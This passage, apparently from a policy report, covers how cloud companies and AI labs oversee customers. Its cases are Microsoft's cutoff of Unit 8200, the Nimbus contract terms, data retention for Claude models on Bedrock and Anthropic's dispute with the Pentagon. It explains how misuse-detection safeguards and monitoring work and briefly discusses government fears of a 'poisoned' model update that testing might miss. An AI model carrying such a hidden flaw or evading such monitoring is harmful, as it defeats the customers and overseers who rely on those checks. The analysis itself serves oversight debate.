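The Israeli military gave journalists no on-the-record response at the time, according to Lawfare. Unnamed military officials told Israeli news outlets that Unit 8200 had expected the move and backed up its data, and that the military's capabilities had suffered no damage. The timing supports their account, though they had an obvious reason to play down a loss. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to a Guardian report reproduced in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Microsoft did not disable the services until seven weeks after the article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Amazon did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

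Microsoft kept supplying the ministry with other services, including cybersecurity. According to a story carried by SecurityWeek, the company would not tell the Associated Press how it would prevent the military from moving the surveillance work to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. The decision probably ended Microsoft's part in storing the calls, but there is little sign that it ended the surveillance.

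The episode did have commercial effects. Citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* reported in May 2026 that some of Israel's defence computing had moved to Amazon and Google. The defence ministry was expected to renew its main Microsoft contracts, though probably on a smaller scale.

Globes also reported that Microsoft had examined whether its Israeli office was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's work. If it wasn't, encryption and privacy don't fully explain why Microsoft didn't know more about that work. Some of the changes Microsoft announced in June address this. It will strengthen its reviews before signing national security contracts and reexamine how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries. An employee with a clearance may know what a customer is doing but not be allowed to tell a manager abroad.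 Microsoft has also opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

### The Nimbus contract

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. The reported terms give them much less power than Microsoft had.

Google has repeatedly said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and usage policy. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an overview published by the Israeli government. According to the overview, only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply, and the government may use any service in the suppliers' catalogues. A separate document about the Nimbus marketplace for third-party software rules out all restrictions, including "permitted use" rules.

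In December 2020, before the bid, a Google lawyer warned executives that the contract would be non-negotiable and that the government could change it unilaterally. The lawyer also expected Google to have almost no ability to sue for damages if the government broke the rules on permitted uses.

In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract with Google and Amazon. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republishes +972's account, says that the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their technology, even if it violates their terms of service, and that they face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they do. A finance ministry analysis lists only a few limits on the government, which may not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

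Officials wanted these terms because they feared that a foreign court, or pressure from employees and shareholders, might lead a supplier to cut Israel off. The companies beat Microsoft to the contract, reportedly in part because they accepted the terms.

The documents also describe a secret warning system. If a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the company must send the government a payment within 24 hours. The amount is based on the country's telephone code, so 1,000 shekels means the United States (+1) and 3,900 means Italy (+39). If even this coded payment would break the court's order, the company pays 100,000 shekels instead. Former US prosecutors told the Guardian that such signals could violate a gag order. Neither company would say whether it had sent such a signal.

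Google, Amazon and the Israeli government all reject parts of this account. Google called any suggestion that it evades its legal duties "categorically wrong" and said that the terms governing Nimbus had not changed. Amazon said that it has no process for getting around confidentiality orders and does not "have visibility into" its customers' workloads. The finance ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless. It said the agreements protect Israel's vital interests and are confidential.

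None of these replies explains what the adjusted terms allow. Google could be right that a usage policy governs Nimbus if the adjusted terms contain one, but the government's overview makes it hard to believe that Google's ordinary policy applies in full. The evidence for the ban on suspension comes from leaked documents, which are weaker evidence than a published contract but fit both the overview and the lawyer's warning.

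### How much oversight should an owner have?

The case for giving owners more oversight starts with people who are affected by a contract but never signed it. The Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 reportedly stored could not enforce Microsoft's terms, and the customer did not want to. Rights groups have therefore pressed the suppliers to act. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) describes a joint letter to Microsoft, and EFF, a digital rights group, complained in 2026 that neither Google nor Amazon had taken meaningful action over Nimbus.

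Providers could add some oversight with little loss of customer privacy. If an intelligence agency asks for its own segregated area of a cloud, with room for thousands of terabytes, the provider could require it to explain what the area is for before building it. Reading customers' files would be far more intrusive. In this case, Microsoft staff would also have had to listen to the private calls of the people the policy was meant to protect.

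A government may later demand any data that an owner collects. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. Owners therefore have good reason to record chip hours and identities but not content, and to delete detailed records after a fixed time.

Trade secrets are a bigger worry when the compute owner competes with its customer. SpaceX could use power and network readings to tell when Anthropic starts a large training run, roughly how big it is and whether it has stopped early. A ban on sharing these readings with SpaceX's own AI lab would help, but Anthropic would struggle to detect a breach. An independent auditor could hold the detailed records and tell the owner only whether the customer had exceeded an agreed limit.

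Customers that don't want to be monitored can switch providers. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move from a provider that could cut it off to one that had apparently promised not to. A provider that tightens its rules alone may lose the customers it most wants to check, and their next provider may know even less about them. Applying the same rules to all large providers would reduce this problem within a country, though Heim and colleagues expect some work to move abroad. A provider acting alone can still refuse to take part, and moving a large system takes the customer time and money.

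The hardest objection to answer is that private companies would be judging conduct that may be lawful where it happens. Smith answers that Microsoft, "not a government or a country", can decide what it sells, as any company can. That is reasonable when the customer has other suppliers, but less convincing when a hospital system or a national government already depends on the service, or when the compute owner would profit from the customer's failure.

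A court or regulator would be a more legitimate judge than a cloud company, but it may be slow or belong to the government whose conduct is in question. In the meantime, contracts can narrow the company's discretion by defining the forbidden use, giving the customer a short time to answer, and sending disputes to an independent reviewer. The company could suspend service before these steps only where waiting would put lives at risk, and would owe damages if the reviewer found it had no good grounds.

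## Models sold through other companies' clouds

Microsoft both wrote the usage policy that Unit 8200 reportedly broke and ran the cloud. When an AI lab sells its model through a cloud company, the lab owns the model and sets the rules for its use. But the cloud company holds the customer's account and usually the prompts, so the lab needs the cloud company's help to enforce many of those rules.

### The path of one request

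Suppose an insurer uses Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to summarize a claim through Amazon Bedrock. The insurer's software sends the claim to AWS, which checks that the insurer's account may use the model and then runs the model on AWS machines. Anthropic owns the model, but the copy of the weights that AWS uses sits in AWS accounts that Anthropic can't enter.

Safety classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests, check the prompt. When Fable 5 launched, AWS said that an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer harmful prompts about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. AWS returns the answer and bills the insurer. The charge appears under the model provider's name, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*.

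The customer usually has to follow two companies' rules. Under the terms Anthropic (2024) published for Claude on Google's cloud, the customer must obey both Anthropic's usage policy and Google's policies. The customer pays Google at rates that Anthropic sets. Anthropic receives figures such as the volume of use, but not the prompts or answers. It can ask a customer to confirm its identity and explain what it is doing. If Anthropic reasonably believes that a customer has broken the rules, it can require Google to suspend that customer.

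Google still has to carry out the suspension. Anthropic similarly depended on AWS in June 2026, when it withdrew two models to comply with export restrictions. It asked AWS to revoke every customer's access, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*.

The company that bills for a model doesn't always run it. When Claude became available on Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, in November 2025, Anthropic ran it on its own infrastructure and Microsoft handled access and billing. AWS sells Claude through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles any stored data as it does for its direct customers, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. An insurer that pays for both services through AWS could therefore have its prompts to the same model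 held by different companies, depending on which service its employees use.

### Direct sale, resale and licensing

Unlike resale, a licence lets another company build the lab's model into its own products and sell them on its own terms.

| | Direct sale | Resale on the host's machines | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Claude from Anthropic | Claude on Bedrock or Google Cloud | OpenAI's models at Microsoft |
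| Who has the weights | Lab | Lab, with a copy on the host's machines | Lab and licensee |
| Who runs the model | Lab, often on rented machines | Host | Licensee |
| Whose terms apply | Lab's | Lab's and host's | Licensee's, within the limits of the licence |
| Who can see the prompt | Lab | Host | Licensee |
| Who can cut off the customer | Lab | Host, by its own choice or at the lab's request | Licensee |

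Under the best-known licence, Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in its Copilot products and sells them to other businesses on Azure. Palazzolo, Holmes and Heeter reported in *Anthropic's Antitrust Advantage* that Microsoft had access to GPT-4's weights, which would have let it recreate much of OpenAI's software. They considered Anthropic much more independent of the cloud companies that had invested in it.

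Microsoft and OpenAI have revised their agreement several times. In January 2025, OpenAI gained the right to use other compute suppliers, as long as it offered Microsoft the chance to provide new capacity first. Microsoft gave up that right of first refusal in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

The October revision also changed what happens if OpenAI builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Previously, Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached it. Now an independent panel must confirm any announcement that OpenAI has reached AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whether or not that happens. Its rights to models built after AGI come with "appropriate safety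 guardrails".

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. OpenAI can now use resellers as Anthropic does, but Microsoft keeps its access to the models.

The 2032 date protects Microsoft from hold-up, since it has built major products around models it doesn't own. It could also leave OpenAI with little power to stop Microsoft from running a model that OpenAI comes to consider dangerous, depending on what the safety guardrails require. The companies' announcement didn't define those guardrails.

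### Why Anthropic began storing prompts

Before June 2026, many businesses used Claude under zero data retention, so nobody kept their prompts or the model's answers. On 9 June, Anthropic ended this option by default for its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on every platform that offered them. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, and only approved partners can use Mythos.

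Anthropic uses the term Covered Models for models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create a higher risk if misused. By 9 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The default is to keep prompts and answers for 30 days and then delete them, unless a safety investigation or legal duty requires longer storage.

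Anthropic's reason is that some misuse shows up only across many requests. A single question about a network weakness may come from someone trying to fix it, but a long series of related questions from several accounts may reveal an espionage campaign. Stolen credentials cause a similar problem, because each of the thief's requests may look normal for the company that owns the account. A classifier that checks one request and then discards it can't detect these patterns.

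This is a good argument for keeping data for some time, but not necessarily for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued for storage over "a meaningful period of time" without showing that detection needed exactly 30 days. A shorter period would expose less confidential data, but it might miss slow attacks.

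### How Bedrock enforced the rule

AWS turned Anthropic's rule into a setting. In the June version of AWS's *Data retention*, a customer could choose among three main modes:

- `none` meant that AWS stored nothing and shared nothing.
- `default` meant that AWS followed the model's normal policy and might store data, but didn't give it to the model's developer.
- `provider_data_share` let AWS store the data and share it with the developer.

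Fable 5 and Mythos 5 accepted only `provider_data_share`. A customer that wanted to use them had to choose this mode explicitly.

A customer can set a mode for its whole account and for individual projects within it. Either can also be set to `inherit`, which leaves the decision to the next level. Bedrock finds the effective mode with this rule:

effective mode = first setting that isn't `inherit`, in the order project → account → model default

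Suppose the insurer's account is set to `none` and its claims project is set to `inherit`. Bedrock checks the project first, and because it is set to `inherit`, Bedrock uses the account's setting and blocks the request to Fable 5. If an administrator then changes the project to `provider_data_share`, Bedrock uses that setting instead of the account's stricter one. The request goes through, and under the June rules Anthropic could receive the claim and the answer and keep them for up to 30 days.

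A strict account setting therefore doesn't limit what a project can do. An insurer that wants such a limit has to add a separate policy that stops its staff from choosing any other mode.

AWS later added the `aws_review` mode, under which AWS stores the data and its own staff may review it. The current version of AWS's *Data retention* ranks the modes from least to most permissive as `none`, `default`, `aws_review` and `provider_data_share`. A request runs if the effective mode is at least as permissive as the model requires. The table applies the current rules to an ordinary customer.

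| Project setting | Account setting | Effective mode | Request to Fable 5 | Request to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `inherit` | `none` | `none` | Blocked | Runs, nothing stored |
| `none` | `aws_review` | `none` | Blocked | Runs, nothing stored |
| `inherit` | `default` | `default` | Blocked | Runs, nothing stored |
| `aws_review` | `none` | `aws_review` | Runs, AWS stores the data | Runs, nothing stored |

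The last column shows that a mode only permits storage. Opus 4.8 doesn't require storage, so AWS stores nothing even when the customer allows it.

A customer can let AWS process a request in another region when the nearest one is busy. AWS then keeps the stored prompt in the region that processed it, so a European company that must keep its data in Europe also has to check this setting.

### What customers objected to

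Many companies had chosen Bedrock because the model's developer never saw their data. AWS told them at launch that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary" once they opted in. The security researcher Chris Farris argued in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that Bedrock had stopped being a neutral broker between companies and model developers.

The change also made Anthropic another company that handled the customer's data, so a regulated business might have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. InfoQ quotes a German user who called the rule a "deal breaker". Another user had an agreement with AWS that covered health data but didn't know whether Anthropic would sign one.

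Farris also worried that US authorities could demand the stored data from Anthropic. This was a weaker reason to prefer the old arrangement, since AWS is also an American company, but under the old arrangement with zero retention there would have been no stored prompts to demand.

His complaint about the launch is harder to dismiss. AWS released the new data-sharing setting with the models, without warning security teams, and published instructions for blocking it only later. Anyone with the right key could change the setting for a whole account before the security team knew it existed.

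Microsoft was selling Fable 5 on Foundry, but on 10 June Reuters cited a report by The Verge that the company was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the retention rule. The reported concern was about customer data and confidential information. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, Microsoft told staff to use its own alternatives, though models from other partners were still available.

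Anthropic replied that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never would. By default, its staff can't read stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log they can't alter records each review. These limits reduce the risk of snooping, but they didn't help a bank whose rules forbid outsiders from seeing certain documents at all.

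Anthropic had warned in a report that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Competitors didn't follow, and Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced its own zero-retention arrangement in August.

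thezvi lists the retention rule among the reasons why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. He also mentions strong competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of some Claude models, so it is hard to tell how much business the rule itself cost.

### Moving the stored data

Anthropic kept the 30-day rule but changed where the data goes and who may read it. By the launch of Fable 5.1, around the start of September, Bedrock customers needed the `aws_review` mode. In this mode, Amazon's staff do any human review, according to an AWS post that HKU SPACE republished as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. Bedrock no longer shares the content with model developers, even for customers who still have the old `provider_data_share` setting. On Google's cloud, the stored data stays with Google.

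Anthropic makes no similar promise for Microsoft Foundry on its retention page. It tells Foundry customers with zero retention to create a separate Azure subscription if they want to use Covered Models.

A bank that already trusts AWS with its records will find the new arrangement much easier to accept, but Anthropic must rely on another company's reviewers to recognize misuse of its model. Those reviewers may know more than Anthropic about the customer's account but less about how people misuse Claude.

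In September Anthropic also offered some eligible customers temporary zero retention on Fable for their own internal business applications. AWS approves this for a particular account and model, in coordination with Anthropic. Bedrock then adds `none` to the modes that the model accepts for that account. With this approval, the insurer in the earlier example could leave its account at `none` and still use Fable 5.

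Approved customers still have to follow Anthropic's usage policy, and the classifiers still check their requests as they arrive. But Anthropic gives up the ability to look back over many requests, which was the reason for the June rule. It can withdraw the exemption, including for misuse. Anthropic presumably considers a known bank less likely to launch an attack than an unknown customer, although someone using stolen credentials can look like the bank.

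### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The temporary exemption was meant to last until a new system was ready. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large US banks, and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The customer can keep the 30 days of prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. According to Metz, the cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds a possible attack, it sends the customer an alert with details of the conversations. It also alerts Anthropic, which can't open the data. The customer's staff then decide what to do.

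Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company charges for storing and moving data. The customer also has to pay people to read the alerts, which could cost more than the storage if there are many false alarms. For example, if the system sends 40 alerts a month and each takes an analyst three hours to check, the work takes 120 hours a month, or most of a full-time job.

The system deals with the main objection, because a bank can use its own cleared staff to review sensitive documents. But it is less private than Anthropic's description suggests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised "complete privacy", the same as under zero retention. The system does keep prompts private from Anthropic, but unlike zero retention, it stores them for 30 days. During that time, a court could order the customer to produce them, or a thief could steal them from the customer's storage.

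It also works better against stolen credentials than against misuse approved by the customer's own managers. A company whose credentials have been stolen has good reason to act on an alert, but managers who approved the misuse would be reviewing themselves. Anthropic would know that its software had raised an alarm and could ask questions or suspend the customer, but it would have to decide without seeing the evidence.

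Metz reported that Anthropic planned to release an early version on 23 November. As of early December, Anthropic still describes the rollout as phased, and the 30-day rule remains the default for customers outside the program. On Bedrock, customers eligible for the program can get zero retention on Covered Models. Some customers can therefore use Fable without having their prompts stored, while others have to accept storage by Anthropic or a cloud company.

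OpenAI is testing a different approach, private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its model processes them. If it works, OpenAI would see less than Anthropic sees under the new safeguards, and any content checks would have to run inside the protected system.

### How much Anthropic depends on resellers

A lab that needs a reseller's customers may find it hard to insist on strict rules. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), based on a draft filing, found that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, went through Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. Reuters calculated that the platforms kept about $351 million, or 16% of those sales.

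The share then almost stopped growing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that the three cloud companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. But total revenue was much larger, and the fees Anthropic paid to sales partners, including the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how to count these sales. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud marketplace and the platform keeps $16, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and $16 of costs. It argues that it is the real seller because it sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's profit would be the same if it reported only the remaining $84 as revenue.

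At the end of 2025, the platforms were also responsible for collecting about $545 million, or 60%, of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. A dispute with a platform could therefore delay payments to Anthropic even if every customer paid on time.

In the draft filing, Anthropic warned that its many ties to the cloud companies "could give rise to conflicts of interest" and hurt its access to compute. The cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which might affect how much compute they give it and how hard they sell its models. They could also give their own models better prices or more prominent placement, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

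Staff at the FTC, a US competition regulator, studied the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic.

The cloud companies' power over Anthropic comes much more from their chips and customers than from their shares, which give them little direct power over its rules. Hindustan Times puts Amazon's economic stake at about 9% and Google's at at least 6.6%. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that normally has no votes.

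The Covered Models case suggests that Anthropic has bargaining power too. AWS gave up one of Bedrock's main selling points to offer Fable 5 on launch day, probably because it feared losing customers to a competitor that had the model. Three months later, customers had pressured Anthropic into letting the data stay with the host, but Anthropic kept the rule.

### Which controls survive resale

Anthropic can still decide which models a cloud company may sell, what they cost and what conditions customers must accept. It doesn't need the host's goodwill for the next model, because it can refuse to hand that model over. That threat is less useful for controlling a model the host already runs. Anthropic would also lose a large part of its revenue if it carried out the threat against Amazon or Google.

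The usage policy still applies as a contract term, and the classifiers come with the model. But on Bedrock the model runs on machines Anthropic can't access, so Anthropic has to trust AWS to run the whole system as agreed.

Several other controls depend on the host. Anthropic told investors that identity checks vary with how customers reach its models, according to NDTV Profit. On Bedrock, AWS stores the prompts, decides which flagged ones its staff should read, and switches off an account when Anthropic asks. AWS has good reasons to stop criminals from using its cloud, but it also loses revenue when it cuts off a customer.

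The 2024 terms for Google's cloud let Anthropic demand a suspension but set no deadline for Google to act. The private agreement between the two companies may set one. If it doesn't, adding one would be an easy improvement, since a few hours could matter during a cyberattack. An independent auditor could also check a sample of the host's reviews and tell Anthropic how often the host missed misuse, without giving Anthropic the prompts.

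Under a licence like Microsoft's, the lab has even fewer controls once it has handed over the weights. It can't require the licensee to suspend a customer unless the licence gives it that right, and it may not know who the customer is. A lab that wants such powers has to negotiate them before it signs.

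## Government customers and limits on use

When Anthropic sells Claude through a commercial cloud, it can ask the host to suspend a customer. It has less power over the US military, which uses Claude on secure systems that Anthropic can't enter, so the limits in the contract depend mostly on the military's willingness to follow them. In 2026 the Trump administration demanded that Anthropic drop the last two limits. When Anthropic refused, the administration tried to shut it out of all government work.

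### Two uses that Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. That July the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

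By January 2026, the usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that fire without human involvement.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand beyond GenAI.mil by ordering his staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

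Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the bans in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given how serious a mistake could be. Anthropic also believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

A better model might remove the first objection, but it would make the second more serious. Suppose an agency lawfully holds the travel records, purchases and public posts of a million people. If an analyst needs two hours to build a profile of one person, profiling everyone would take 1,000 analysts about a year. With a capable model, a handful of staff could do it, and the agency might not need any new legal power.

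### From ultimatum to designation

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the second implied that the Pentagon needed a model that the first treated as too dangerous to use.

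Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have stopped Google, which also supplies the Pentagon, from selling compute to Anthropic.

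Hegseth signed two formal designations on 3 March, each under a different law:

- Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system.
- Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology products.

Anthropic challenged the first designation in Lin's court in California and the second in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letters, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

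### What Anthropic could see and change

The Pentagon based its case under section 3252 on a four-page memo by Michael. He mainly feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. The table compares what Lin's order accepted from those declarations about Claude Gov with the ordinary commercial service.

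| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Detect harmful use and can sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic can't enforce technically |
| Customer's prompts | Visible to Anthropic on some platforms | Not visible to Anthropic |
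| Switching the model off | Anthropic can do it, or ask the host to | Anthropic can't |
| Changing the model | Anthropic releases a new version | The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it |

Lin concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" any backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. Most of the evidence came from declarations by Anthropic's own staff, but the finding is still strong. The Pentagon controls the systems, had begun auditing them for intrusions and had a strong incentive to contradict Anthropic, yet it offered no evidence against the declarations.

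The government instead changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk of future updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new model.

That fear is harder to rule out, because testing can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a new model fails on one in every 1,000 prompts of a certain kind. A tester who tries 500 such prompts has about a 61% chance of seeing no failure at all (0.999^500). Testing has the same limit for every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government considered Anthropic different because it could no longer trust the company.

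### The ruling of 27 August

On 26 March, Lin first blocked the government's actions with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while a case continues. A week later the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, restored Anthropic's products to its purchasing lists, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

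Anthropic won most of its claims in Lin's final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. The government had also given Anthropic no proper notice or chance to respond before banning it. She found that section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage and did not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

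The judge cited detailed evidence of retaliation. Anthropic had worked under the same two bans for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance and raised no supply chain concern. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials also kept seeking Anthropic's help after calling it a threat, and by April they were discussing how to use its new Mythos model. However, the administration briefly put export controls on a later version in June, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

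The ruling does not require the Pentagon to keep Claude or accept Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so it could, for example, let the $200 million agreement lapse because it wants a supplier that allows all lawful uses. But it can't punish Anthropic for its public stance by telling a shipbuilder to stop using Claude for the shipbuilder's civilian customers.

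Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

Anthropic's wins in court did not bring the Pentagon back as a customer. In June, Michael said the Pentagon had finished about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling. Its earlier appeal of the injunction was on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit.

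### The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon

The second designation had stayed in force throughout. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the military gets AI during a war (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). They did not decide who was right but agreed to hear the case quickly.

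On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under section 4713 without any bad motive, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to qualify. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

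This is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic had no backdoor. Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, but it decides before delivery how the model will behave, and the majority was concerned with that earlier stage.

The two courts disagree about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because of the contract dispute, not because of anything Anthropic had said, and pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. The difference between the two laws can't explain this disagreement, since Hegseth signed both designations on the same day after the same events. Each court may be partly right. The contract dispute is enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its own systems, but not why the president banned Claude from agencies that had no part in the dispute.

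Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that under the majority's reading, the government could designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that, under that reading, a software company might count as a risk if it can cut off customers for not paying, because it could "deny" the government access, or if it can push updates to its product. Suspension rights, safety filters and updates are among the main controls that AI suppliers have, so a lab that keeps them could give a government customer grounds for excluding it. The government would still have to find that the exclusion was necessary for national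 security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The majority didn't make the second test very demanding, since it accepted that the Pentagon could prefer a "clean break" to reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time.

The surviving ban covers work for the Pentagon, not the whole federal government or a contractor's other business. It is unclear, for example, whether a contractor could use a payroll or hiring tool that runs on Claude if some of its staff work on military projects. According to National Law Review, some contractors are likely to drop Anthropic's products altogether to avoid the question.

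On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small number of cases to predict from. The designation stands until the court acts.

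### What other labs accepted

Before the break, the Pentagon had asked OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic to offer their models for unclassified work. Built In reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to lift all guardrails for government users, while Anthropic's Claude was still the only model allowed for classified work. By the summer, the Pentagon was putting OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini on its classified networks.

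OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but said it had several other protections. In a leaked internal memo, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, so his claim needs checking against what each protection can do. Less is public about Google's and xAI's terms.

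A contract limit that restates existing law forbids nothing new, but it makes an illegal use a breach of contract as well, which gives the supplier a reason to stop work. If the law later becomes more permissive, the limit may loosen too, unless the contract ties it to the law as it stood at signing.

Under cloud-only deployment, the model runs only in a data centre, so the military can't easily build it into a drone that has to work without a connection. But the military could still use the model to choose targets and send them to the drone.

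A supplier's own safety filters can block a plainly forbidden request, but they will have trouble detecting mass surveillance. Like the attacks that led Anthropic to store prompts, it may show up only across many requests.

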